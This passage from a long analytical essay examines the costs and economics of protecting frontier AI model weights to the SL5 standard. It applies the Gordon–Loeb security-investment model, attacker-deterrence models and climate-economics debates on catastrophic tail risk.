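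The result changes if the developer counts only its own losses, which were $3 billion of the $15 billion. A year without SL5 would then cost it $1.2 billion, so it would spend $9 billion to finish the job only if it expected the danger to last more than seven years. Otherwise it would never use the option to finish, and the option would be worth nothing to it.

Early work also helps only if the developer recognises the danger in time. Switching on SL5 would not recover weights stolen the month before, and it might not remove a spy already on the staff or a flaw planted in a chip. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the group, predicts that AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, at least about two years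 before SL5 is due. If its models already justify SL5, the company can no longer treat SL5 as an option to hold for later, and each month it waits to start the slow work adds a month of exposure.

### Estimates of the cost

The standard does not include a cost estimate. Two of the published figures come from people with experience of the problem, but neither person shows how they arrived at their figure. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's study of model weights, puts the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres for the United States at tens of billions of dollars. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, guessed in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. He said that this was not a well-calibrated estimate.

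| Type of cost | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 data centres for the whole country | tens of billions of dollars | rough estimate by Nevo |
| SL5 at one company | a third of its budget | guess by Ladish |
| Research needed before SL5 is possible | up to five years | RAND's 2024 view, as Ladish describes it |
| Preparing for SL5 | until 2028 or 2029, then six months to switch it on | the task force's target |
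| Staff for ASL-3, Anthropic's 2025 standard | 5 to 10 per cent of employees | Anthropic's expectation |
| Better security and alignment at Anthropic | at least six weeks' delay to one training run | announced in November 2026 |

These figures include no separate price for SL4 and no percentage estimate of how much SL5 would slow research. The last two rows come from actual plans, but those plans cover much weaker protection or a mixture of security and other work.

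The two money estimates are closer than they look. In late 2026 Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, so a third of its total budget would be at least $13 billion a year, or roughly $40 billion over three years. But Ladish was talking about much smaller companies, and the share of the budget needed for security has probably fallen since. Shielding and secure chips cost more as a company adds computers, but the cost of research into better defences need not rise. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, of which $40 billion would be only 5 per cent.

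EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the delay, but gives no dollar figure for security. The delay may well be the six-week one that Amodei announced eleven days later. According to Rojas, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from the teams that advance its models. Much of their new work was on alignment, so the number is a poor guide to how many staff security needs.

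*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay might last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. Investors did not seem to mind. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it gives little support to the idea that shareholders will punish any company that slows down for safety.

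The estimates also seem to leave out lost sales, which could be the largest cost. The SL5 network has no external connections, so customers could not use a model that existed only there. Thiergart and colleagues argue that a model able to automate research will be worth more inside the company than on sale. That may be right, and the developer could still sell an older model. But it would lose whatever customers would have paid for the better one, and it might lose some of them to a competitor still selling its best.

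False alarms would be expensive too. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a think tank's review of existing standards, points out that a company loses computing time when it isolates machines after an alert. At Anthropic's rate of spending, shutting down a tenth of its computers for a day would waste about $11 million. A security team under pressure to avoid that loss might wait too long to act on a real alarm.

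### Whether SL5 would slow research too much

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, sets out the objection that strong security slows research too much, then argues against it. He wrote soon after the release of GPT-4.5 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. According to the objection, no company in that position could accept security that halved the speed of its research or annoyed researchers into leaving for a rival. Requiring government clearances would exclude many foreign researchers, so it might destroy the lead it was supposed to protect.

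Thiergart (2025), the standard's lead author, agrees with much of this. In *Security*, a talk given while the task force was getting started, Thiergart called government clearances too slow for the industry, said that extreme compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much, and doubted that engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The draft reflects these concerns by replacing clearances with private vetting and allowing offices in cities such as San Francisco, linked to the data centres by encrypted lines. Outside the enclaves, AI models can run experiments in confined environments before people have fully reviewed the code.

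These concessions help some researchers much more than others. Inside an enclave, nobody may write code interactively, and staff have to test and sign every program before it runs. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need its weights, so they would have to work inside the enclave. Someone who now tries twenty small changes in an afternoon might manage one or two. Much of that research is about making models safer, so a developer that makes its model harder to steal could end up understanding it less well.

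Brundage's main reply is that developers need to protect only the weights of a few models, because guarding most of their ideas would cost too much. A developer could keep the weights in something like a vault and let staff send questions in and get answers out. Brundage also expects the cost to fall as companies practise and share what they learn.

Brundage argues that strong security can coexist with use, citing nuclear weapons, which must be ready at all times, and the master keys behind secure websites, on which billions of people rely. Both examples show that determined organisations can guard a valuable object for decades. But a master key is used only for signing, so engineers can build a device that does nothing else, whereas thousands of researchers use a model for open-ended work and some want to change it every day. The comparison fits a finished model that only answers questions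 much better than one still in training.

The goal Brundage defends is also narrower than the draft standard, which covers research ideas and sabotage as well as weights. The drafters partly allow for this difference by making the building rules depend on what a developer wants to protect. A developer could reasonably reject the full standard as too slow and still build the vault. On the evidence so far, this seems the better choice for most models. The full standard is easier to justify for a model that can do research by itself, because a rival that stole its ideas or corrupted its work could do nearly as much damage as one that stole its weights.

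### Whether secure weights encourage racing

Another objection is that strong security, even if it cost nothing, could make AI development more dangerous by giving competitors more reason to hurry. If anyone can steal the winner's model, winning a race to build advanced AI is worth little and losing is not so bad, because the loser can easily catch up. Strong security lets the winner keep its advantage, which makes winning more valuable and losing worse.

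Suppose an exclusive lead is worth $100 billion, and a developer can raise its chance of winning it by 10 percentage points if it spends another $5 billion. If there is an 80 per cent chance that someone steals the model and eliminates the lead, winning is worth $20 billion on average. The extra chance is then worth only $2 billion, so the developer doesn't spend the money. If security cuts the chance of theft to 20 per cent, the extra chance is worth $8 billion, and the developer spends the $5 billion.

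*Hot Take*, a forum post that makes this argument, also gives a reason to doubt it. If weak security discouraged investment, investors should have avoided companies that states could probably steal from, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. They probably invested partly because theft would take only some of a developer's profits. The developer would keep its customers and might earn a great deal from a lead of a few months before anyone copied its model. If so, security affects profits less than the example suggests.

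A secure lead can also make it easier to slow down. A developer that is a year ahead could spend six months on safety tests and still finish first, but only if its rivals cannot steal the model in the meantime. Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model when the company is clearly ahead would mean much less if a state could steal that model and continue developing it. Secure weights don't guarantee that the leader will use its time this way, and a leader that expected to dominate the world might not.

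A government that could neither steal nor match its rival's model might try to sabotage the project instead. Thiergart expects this temptation to grow sharply once models can do most AI research, because even a short interruption might then put the victim permanently behind. Thiergart therefore thinks security would still matter if China caught up with the United States. But a country confident that nobody can sabotage its project has one less reason to hold back.

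The racing argument is probably right about the direction of the effect, at least for governments that care most about power over their rivals. It is weaker as a reason to leave weights unprotected. The post sets aside misuse and concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone worried mainly about misuse. Making theft easy would also be a poor way to discourage racing, because it would give the most dangerous models to whoever was best at stealing them. Limits on the pace of development would address the problem more directly.

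### Who should pay

Nevo gives two reasons why companies will spend too little on security if governments leave them alone. The first is that some of the harm would fall on others. For example, a foreign state might plant a hidden flaw in a model to use in a future war, and the developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime. The second, which Anthropic also cites, is that a company acting alone would be at a disadvantage against its competitors. Ladish thought existing incentives might get companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5.

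The most ambitious proposal is Nevo's, in which the US government would build and own the data centres and companies would help run them, much as contractors run the national laboratories. It would start with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. In an emergency, the pilots could also house a model found after training to need the highest protection. The plan has option value because the government would learn from the cheap stages before committing tens of billions of dollars. Nevo argues that preparing in this way does not itself slow AI progress. That is mostly true, though it would occupy engineers who could be doing something else. Preparation also does not protect any weights until someone decides to use it.

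Brundage wants governments and charities to pay for things that many companies can use, including research on secure chips, tax credits for chipmakers, and free, well-documented software that lets staff use a model without being able to copy it. Thiergart suggests rewards for developers that reach a given level, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. Some help could come only from a government. Nevo wants the NSA and the CIA to take part in mock attacks every three months, using methods that commercial testers cannot replicate, and federal agencies to help developers screen staff.

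Taxpayers could fairly object to subsidising companies this rich. The developers create the danger, and Anthropic's cash alone would probably cover the tens of billions in Nevo's estimate. The public would benefit from the protection, but that doesn't mean it should pay, just as benefiting from clean air doesn't oblige it to buy filters for factories. A law binding every leading American developer, like the one Amodei has proposed, would remove much of the competitive disadvantage without a subsidy.

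The case for public funding is much stronger for shared research than for a company's own buildings. Once someone works out how to stop a host computer from reading an accelerator's memory, every developer can use the method, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. A Red Zone protects only the company that owns it. A sensible division would have the public fund the research, mock attacks and vetting, and have developers pay for their own sites under a common rule.

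Government ownership would also change who controls the models. An agency that owned the only buildings secure enough for the most capable systems could decide which companies used those buildings and on what terms, and its staff would become insiders. Americans who worry mainly about foreign spies might accept that. But people in other countries would bear part of the loss from a catastrophe and have no say in how the agency used its control.

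## The Gordon–Loeb model of security spending

The imaginary developer's expected loss of $750 million a year sets an upper limit on how much is worth spending on security, whoever pays for it. The amount worth spending is lower, because real protection only makes a theft less likely, and each extra dollar usually achieves less than the one before. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) set out what became the standard model for this problem.

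### How the model works

A firm will lose *L* if someone breaches a particular set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. If the firm spends nothing more on security, the chance of a breach is *v*. If it spends *z*, the chance falls to *S(z, v)*. The firm chooses the *z* that makes its net benefit as large as possible:

*(v − S(z, v)) × L − z*

The first part is the reduction in expected loss, and the second is what the reduction cost. The firm should keep spending for as long as another dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar. (In the original paper *L* already includes the chance that anyone attacks. The examples here treat an attack as certain, so *L* is just the size of the loss.)

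Everything then depends on *S*, the curve that links spending to the chance of a breach. Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always lowers the chance, at a diminishing rate, and can bring it as close to zero as the firm is willing to pay for. They work with two families of curves that behave this way:

- *S = v/(αz + 1)ᵝ*
- *S = v^(αz + 1)*

Both families use *α* to measure how much protection a dollar buys, and the first also uses *β*, which is at least 1. In the first family, the optimal spending never falls as information becomes more vulnerable. In the second, it may be zero for very vulnerable information, because protecting it costs too much. In one of the paper's examples, with a loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if the initial chance of a breach is between about 10 and 70 per cent.

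As an example of information too vulnerable to be worth protecting, Gordon and Loeb give the news that a company wants to sell one of its businesses. So many people can leak this news that even mild secrecy is expensive. Research ideas at an AI developer are in much the same position, but weights are not, which supports Brundage's advice to concentrate on the weights.

### The 37 per cent limit

For both families, the best spending never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss *vL*. (*e* is the constant 2.718.) The proof for the second family is short. Write *x* for *−αvL* ln *v*, which is positive because ln *v* is negative. The best spending, as a share of the expected loss, is then:

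*(ln x)/x*

The firm's optimal spending, as a share of its original expected loss, is largest when *x = e*, where it equals 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent. The firm still expects to lose another 37 per cent, so it is better off by the remaining 26 per cent. For the first family with *β* = 1, the maximum share is 25 per cent, and it rises towards 37 per cent as *β* grows.

Lelarge (2012) proved in *Coordination in Network Security Games* that the limit holds for any curve that is log-convex in spending, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining chance of a breach than the last dollar did. A firm faces roughly this kind of curve if it can choose from many independent protections, each stopping some fraction of the attacks that get past the others, and it buys the best value first.

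If the limit applies to the imaginary developer, it should spend at most $276 million a year on security, not $750 million. If it counts only its own losses of $150 million a year, it should spend at most $55 million. Anthropic's six-week delay would cost such a developer roughly $150 million to $300 million, several times the most that its own losses could justify spending in a year.

The limit fails for other curves. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which dropped several of the original assumptions. In some of them, for instance, the first dollars achieve less than later ones. Willemson then found one that keeps all the assumptions. Its basic form is:

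*S = v(1 − z/b)ᵏ*

Here *b* is the price of perfect security. If *k* is just above 2 and *b* equals the expected loss, the firm should spend almost half its expected loss, which removes about three quarters of the chance of a breach. (A small change to the far end of the curve, where the chance would otherwise reach zero, brings it within the original rules.)

Willemson also relaxed a technical condition on how smoothly the curve bends, which let *k* fall towards 1 and the best spending rise towards 100 per cent. A firm spending that much would gain almost nothing from its security, since it would pay nearly a dollar for each dollar of expected loss it avoided. The 50 per cent case is more interesting for weights because each dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining chance of a breach than the last, as might happen when a developer is closing the last few routes to a file.

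### A worked budget

The first family with *β* = 1 gives a formula simple enough to use by hand. The firm wants to minimise its total cost, which is the expected loss that remains plus the spending:

*vL/(αz + 1) + z*

Another dollar of spending cuts the first term by *αvL/(αz + 1)²*. Setting this equal to one dollar gives *(αz + 1)² = αvL*, and therefore:

*z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α*

If *αvL* is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of loss.

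Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10 chance of having its weights stolen, and *α* is 1/($100 million), so the first $100 million of spending halves that chance. These inputs and the three losses in the table are illustrative.

| Loss from a theft | Expected loss with no spending | Best spending | Share of expected loss | Chance of theft afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $216 million | 22% | 3.2% |
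| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $3.1 billion | 3.1% | 0.32% |
| $100 trillion | $10 trillion | $31.5 billion | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The recommended budget depends heavily on *L*. A developer that treats theft as a commercial setback should spend $216 million, while one that treats it as the loss of most of a year's world output should spend 146 times as much. Because the budget grows roughly with the square root of the loss, a loss 100 times larger calls for a budget only about 10 to 15 times larger. The 37 per cent limit is little help for the larger losses, since it would allow $37 billion of spending on the trillion-dollar loss, twelve times the best amount.

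The other inputs matter too. The next table keeps the chance at 1 in 10 but varies how much protection the money buys. The last row uses the second family of curves.

| What spending buys | Best spending if *L* = $10 billion | *L* = $1 trillion | *L* = $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 million halves the chance | $90 million | $990 million | $10 billion |
| First $100 million halves it | $216 million | $3.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
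| First $1 billion halves it | nothing | $9 billion | $99 billion |
| Every $100 million halves it again | $279 million | $944 million | $1.6 billion |

When protection gets more expensive, the best budget can rise or fall. If halving the chance of theft costs $1 billion, a developer facing a $10 billion loss should spend nothing extra on security, but one facing a $1 trillion loss should spend three times as much as it would at the lower price. The second and fourth rows assume the same reduction in risk from the first $100 million, but their budgets for the largest loss differ by a factor of 20 because the curves diverge after that. So two people who agree on the size of a catastrophe could still disagree widely about the budget.

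Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for losses this large. They assume that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome, and they say this assumption is unrealistic for a catastrophe. A risk-averse decision-maker would spend more, so the figures for the two larger losses are better read as minimums, if the other inputs are right. The model also requires *L* to be finite, and the formula gives no answer if the expected loss has no finite value, a possibility that climate economists have taken seriously.

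### When most of the loss falls on others

In the original model, *L* is the firm's own loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later account of the model, equates *L* with the value of the information. That works reasonably well for a customer list, but the damage a thief could do with a set of model weights may be much greater than the weights' value to their developer.

In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to firms that ignore external costs. They showed that, for curves that obey the original limit, counting external costs raises optimal spending by at most 37 per cent of the expected external loss.

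Suppose that a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and society as a whole, including the developer, $1 trillion. With the same curve as before:

| | Developer counts only its own loss | Developer counts everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $216 million | $3.1 billion |
| Chance of theft | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| Society's remaining expected loss | $31.6 billion | $3.2 billion |

The developer would spend about 7 per cent of what society would want. An extra $2.8 billion would prevent more than $28 billion of expected loss, but almost all of that benefit would go to other people. Even a careful, well-informed board that agreed completely with its critics about the danger could arrive at $216 million if it counted only the company's own potential losses.

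Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, includes external costs in a model of firms that use AI systems in their own work. A more capable system does more damage when an attacker takes it over, because firms tend to give it wider access. Using AI more widely also gives attackers more ways in. If capability multiplied by breach loss is 1 or less, in the model's units, the firm spends nothing on defending its AI. Above that threshold:

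*defence spending = scale of deployment × (√(capability × breach loss) − 1)*

The firm spends one unit on defence for each unit of AI it deploys when the product is 4, and two units when the product is 9. The threshold exists for the same reason as the one in the worked budget, where the first dollar of defence prevented less than a dollar of loss.

Whether a firm defends its AI at all can therefore depend on whether it counts other people's losses. Suppose the product is 0.8 when the firm counts only its own losses, so it spends nothing. If other people would lose four times as much as the firm, total losses are five times the firm's own, and the product rises to 4. The best level of defence for society is then one unit for each unit of AI.

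Choi also considers a regulator that can limit how widely a firm uses AI but cannot make it spend more on security. In an illustration for financial services, the firm would choose a deployment of 1.84 units. A regulator that controlled both deployment and security spending would cut this to about 0.53, and one that could only limit deployment would have to cut it to 0.26. The comparison is a good argument for laws that require better security directly, instead of only restricting which models companies may release, although the numbers are not estimates for real banks.

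The model covers the takeover of an AI system in use, not the theft of its weights, but parts of it carry over. The number of places where a developer keeps its weights roughly corresponds to deployment. Under the formula, a developer that doubled that number would have to double its security spending to keep the chance of a breach the same. The link between capability and damage may be even stronger for theft, because a firm can limit what its own AI system can reach but cannot control what a thief does with a copy.

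### An attacker who responds

In the original model, attackers behave the same way however much the firm spends. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, add an attacker who knows how strong the defences are and decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs the same and has the same independent chance of success. One success is enough, which fits weight theft well because a thief needs only one copy.

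Suppose that, for the developer with a $10 billion loss, the 1 in 10 probability is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Suppose also that each attempt costs $10 million, RAND's upper limit for an ordinary intelligence operation, and that the weights are worth $1 billion to the attacker. Under the original formula, the developer should spend $216 million, which lowers the chance per attempt to 3.2 per cent. The attacker would then do best to make about 36 attempts, which together have a 69 per cent chance of success, so the developer would probably still lose its weights.

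The developer would do better to spend about $905 million. Each attempt would then have just under a 1 per cent chance of gaining the attacker $1 billion. That is an expected gain of just under $10 million, which is less than an attempt costs, so under the model's assumptions the attacker would not try even once. Ebel and Mitra find that the best level of spending is generally well above what the original model recommends. They also find that this level can jump when the initial vulnerability changes slightly, because partial protection may be a poor compromise between deterring an attacker and saving money.

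The $905 million cost of deterrence depends on what the weights are worth to the attacker, what an attempt costs and how effective the developer's security spending is, but not on the developer's own loss, *L*. A developer still needs a rough estimate of *L* to decide whether deterrence is worth buying, but it doesn't need to settle whether a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion or $100 trillion, because either loss would easily justify the spending.

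The attacker's valuation is also hard to estimate. If the weights were worth $10 billion to the attacker, deterrence would cost about $9.9 billion. A developer that counted only its own $10 billion loss would gain almost nothing by paying that, though society would gain a great deal if its loss were $1 trillion. A government that saw advanced AI as essential to its survival might also keep trying to steal the weights after the attempts stopped making financial sense. If AI agents made attacks cheaper, deterrence would cost even more.

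Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a similar contest over flaws in AI systems. ("Stackelberg" means that one side commits first and the other responds.) The defender pays to find flaws before the attacker does and to repair the system quickly after a successful attack. The attacker then decides how hard to search. Attacking stops being worthwhile when:

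*discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (attacker's gain per day × search productivity)/cost of search*

Search productivity is how quickly a unit of effort finds a flaw. The effects of the two kinds of defence multiply, so it is often best to spend on both. In one of the paper's examples, deterring the attacker costs 2.58 units with both and 3.40 with discovery alone. Deterrence is not always worth the cost. In another example, the best plan is to spend on both and accept a 1 in 3 chance of compromise, down from 1 in 2.

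Weight theft removes most of this model's second defence, which is repair. A company can repair a hacked assistant and end the attacker's gain, but it cannot repair a stolen file. The closest equivalent is the file's gradual loss of value as better models appear. If a leading model's commercial advantage halves every six to twelve months, this loss works like a repair rate of about 0.7 to 1.4 a year. A company that fixed its assistant in a day on average would have a rate of 365 a year. To deter the same attacker from stealing weights, it would have to find flaws roughly 260 to 530 times as fast. These figures are too low for a model that can help design a weapon, because it stays dangerous after it stops being competitive.

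### Protection that comes in steps

The model's smooth curves also poorly describe how developers buy security. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can spend in small increments, with no fixed cost to begin, and they say the 37 per cent result depends on this. Half of an isolated network, for example, may provide no protection. Lelarge likewise notes that investments in new security technology often come in separate steps. RAND's security levels are steps of this kind.

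With steps, the developer compares a few complete packages instead of looking for the best point on a curve. Suppose it has three options:

| Package | Cost | Chance of theft | Total cost if *L* = $10 billion | Total cost if *L* = $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present security | nothing extra | 10% | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Moderate | $500 million | 3% | $800 million | $30.5 billion |
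| Strict | $5 billion | 0.5% | $5.05 billion | $10 billion |

The total cost of a package is its price plus the expected loss that remains. The moderate package has the lowest total cost for any loss between about $7 billion and $180 billion, and the strict one for anything larger. Two directors who put the loss at $300 billion and $30 trillion would therefore both choose the strict package. Offering only a few packages makes the model cruder but easier to use when nobody can estimate *L* precisely, provided that the estimates don't fall on different sides of a boundary. Counter-terrorism analysts use a related method, the break-even probability, to avoid estimating the chance of an attack.

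The percentages in the third column are harder to estimate. The choice between packages depends on how much each would lower the chance of a theft, and Willemson points out that there is no reason to think the standard families of curves describe any real case. An ordinary company can improve its guess because it suffers many small breaches and can see whether they become rarer as it spends more. A developer of advanced AI cannot learn much this way about the theft of its best model, which may happen once or never.

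The developer could hire professional hackers to try to steal a decoy file protected by each security package. The results would give it a few points on the curve for criminals and ordinary spies, which might be enough to justify the moderate package. They would be much weaker evidence about the strict package, because the extra $4.5 billion is meant to stop the most capable states, which commercial testers cannot imitate.

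## Climate economics and losses without a limit

The Gordon–Loeb model can set a budget only if the expected loss is finite. Even if every possible loss is finite, the expected loss can be infinite when the largest losses are not rare enough. Since 2009, climate economists have argued about whether global warming is such a case.

Suppose a theft of model weights has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 billion loss, which adds $100 million to the expected loss. The table shows what larger losses add if each tenfold increase in the size of the loss makes it ten, twenty or five times less likely.

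| Size of the loss | Ten times rarer | Twenty times rarer | Five times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| $1 trillion | $100 million | $25 million | $400 million |
| $10 trillion | $100 million | $12.5 million | $800 million |
| $100 trillion | $100 million | $6.25 million | $1.6 billion |
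| Total so far | $500 million | $194 million | $3.1 billion |
| Total if the rows never stop | infinite | $200 million | infinite |

In practice the number of rows is limited, because the world's possible losses are finite. If each larger loss is ten times rarer than the one before, two more rows would raise the total from $500 million to $700 million. If it is only five times rarer, two more rows would raise it from $3.1 billion to $12.7 billion, and the budget would then depend mostly on the largest loss anyone is willing to include.

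All three columns have a fat tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme outcome shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets worse. The middle column shows that the expected loss can be finite even with a fat tail.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that a society could have reason to pay almost anything to avoid a very unlikely disaster. He called this result the dismal theorem. It rests on an assumption about how harmful extreme poverty is and an argument that people can learn little about extreme events.

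Economists usually assume that losing $1,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one. One standard formula for this sets well-being, or utility, at −1/*C*, where *C* is consumption as a share of today's level. Halving consumption from 1 to 1/2 lowers utility by 1. Halving it again lowers utility by 2, and going from 1/100 to 1/200 lowers it by 100. As consumption nears zero, utility falls without limit.

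Suppose that the growth of consumption over the next two centuries follows a bell curve. If we knew how wide the curve was, extreme falls would be so rare that the expected harm would stay finite. But we have to estimate the width from limited evidence and may get it wrong. If our estimate is right, a fall of six standard deviations (the usual unit of width) has about a 1 in a billion chance. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the true curve is twice as wide, the overall chance of that fall rises to about 1 in 74,000.

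Allowing for every possible width produces Student's t-distribution, which looks much the same in the middle but has fat tails. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount removes the problem.

Weitzman then multiplies the chance of each fall in consumption by the value of an extra unit of consumption after it. His model measures falls on a logarithmic scale, so each step down divides consumption by the same number. The value of an extra unit therefore grows exponentially with each step, faster than the chance of falling that far shrinks. This makes the expected value of one more guaranteed unit in the future infinite. Taken literally, the result implies that society should give up nearly everything it has today to provide that unit.

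To get a finite answer, Weitzman had to add a cap by choosing a lowest possible level of consumption, below which everyone dies. He tied this level to what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. With his utility function and an ordinary degree of risk aversion, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a chance *q* of the end of civilisation works out as:

*share = qV/(1 + qV)*

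Here *V* is the value of what would be lost, per person, as a multiple of yearly consumption.

| Value of what would be lost (*V*) | Share worth paying to remove a 1 in 200 chance | Share worth paying to remove a 1 in 20,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 33% |

Weitzman thought 100 was about right for one person's life and that the figure for civilisation was presumably much higher, though nobody knew how much. The 83 per cent figure is his own example. The theorem in effect means that the share approaches 100 per cent as *V* grows, and that how large *V* should be cannot be determined from evidence about the climate.

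Weitzman thought only some imaginable disasters deserved this treatment. Astronomers know enough about asteroid orbits and past collisions to put the chance of a large strike very low. He put the chance of cataclysmic warming over the next two centuries at about 1 in 100, roughly 10,000 times the chance of such a strike, though he called his climate figures wildly uncertain. He listed runaway computer systems among other possible disasters but did not analyse them. By his test, they look more like climate change than asteroids, because they have no long record and no accepted theory limits the damage they could do.

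### What the theorem needs

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered models of the cost of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. As consumption approaches zero, harm must grow without limit, and the chance of consumption falling that low must shrink slowly enough. Nordhaus thought the first condition was plainly unrealistic. Real societies accept some tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive, but a society that saw zero consumption as an unlimited harm would pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a strike were 1 in 10²⁰ or far smaller.

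To test the second condition, Nordhaus examined how often economies collapse, using data from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in about 1 per cent of ten-year periods. The worst case was Liberia, where war cut output by 89 per cent. From such falls he estimated how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse. At a typical estimate, the theorem would apply only if people had a risk aversion of at least 4 (the utility function −1/*C* has a risk aversion of 2), which he considered higher than economists normally observe.

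This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Nordhaus's estimates for the very worst disasters imply that a risk aversion of about 3.3 would be enough, within the range of 1.5 to 4 that economists use. Those estimates rest on few cases, and the most extreme come from Liberia alone. A collapsing country can also get trade and aid from its neighbours, which would not be possible if the whole world collapsed.

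Nordhaus made the more useful point that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but doesn't include any policy that could change it. If nothing can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they should not affect how much is spent on preventing others. Similarly, a developer should count only the harm that its security would prevent. If a hostile state would build an equally dangerous model a year later anyway, guarding the weights delays the danger by a year, and the security budget should reflect the value of that delay.

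He also suggested a practical test. Suppose a city bans building within 100 metres of an earthquake fault after considering only once-a-century earthquakes. It could repeat the analysis with once-in-1,000-year earthquakes, then once-in-10,000-year ones, and so on. If the best distance levels off, the city can still choose one, though extreme events affect the choice. If the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best distance. A developer could likewise add larger and larger losses to its analysis and see whether each one still changed the security package it would buy.

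The MIT economist Robert Pindyck focused on the cap in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010). He argued that an extra unit of consumption may be worth a great deal to someone close to starvation, but not an infinite amount. He compared two probability distributions for future warming, one thin-tailed and one fat-tailed, that both give about a 10 per cent chance of more than 4.5°C. In his simple model, 10°C of warming would destroy 91 per cent of consumption.

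The table uses his formulas to show the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, compared with a value of 1 without warming. The cap is the temperature above which that value stops rising.

| Cap | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| no cap | 13.0 | infinite |

With a low cap, the thin-tailed description justifies more spending than the fat-tailed one because it makes moderately bad outcomes more likely. Pindyck concluded that a government cannot work out how much to spend from a fat tail alone. He still thought that no elaborate theory was needed to justify acting against an outcome that is nearly as bad as the end of civilisation, reasonably likely and preventable.

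Pindyck seems right that the infinity comes from an unrealistic assumption. But Weitzman had already used a cap, and had warned that it would replace the infinity with a very large number that depended on where the cap was. In the right-hand column, moving the cap from 5°C to 20°C more than doubles the result. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical form. Capping each person's harm may not remove the infinity. The economist Antony Millner showed that some ways of adding up individual welfare make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even when it is only finitely bad for each person.

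### Why the payments cannot simply be added

Climate change is one of several possible catastrophes. Pindyck imagined twelve, each of which would be worth 10 per cent of national income to prevent if it were the only one. Paying that much for all twelve would take 120 per cent of national income, so society cannot be willing to pay the full amount for each.

In *Averting Catastrophes*, Ian Martin and Pindyck (2015) worked out how to choose which catastrophes to prevent. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen unless prevented, and each would halve consumption. Society would give up 40 per cent of its consumption to prevent one, but only 60 per cent to prevent both. Suppose that preventing each costs 35 per cent. Each is then worth preventing on its own. But once society has paid to prevent the first, it is poorer and each further sacrifice hurts more. Preventing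 the second is then worth only 33 per cent, so the best choice is to prevent just one.

They then applied the method to seven real dangers, including pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change, using figures they described as rough. At a risk aversion of 2, society should prevent five of them but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. At 4, it should prevent a climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The chances and costs are the same in both cases, so the change comes entirely from how much people dislike large losses.

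AI was not on their list, and adding it could change which of the other dangers were worth preventing. But one developer's security budget is too small relative to the world economy to do this. Even the $31.5 billion that the Gordon–Loeb formula gave for a $100 trillion loss is about 0.03 per cent of the world's annual output. The problem matters more inside a company, where securing the weights, preventing misuse and making models behave reliably all need some of the same skilled people. A developer that judged each project separately could approve more work than its staff can do.

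### The value of a statistical life

The cap that Weitzman and Pindyck needed can come from what people will pay to reduce ordinary risks. If people will pay $1,000 each to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 of them will together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is not the price of any particular person's life, and few people would accept $10 million for certain death.

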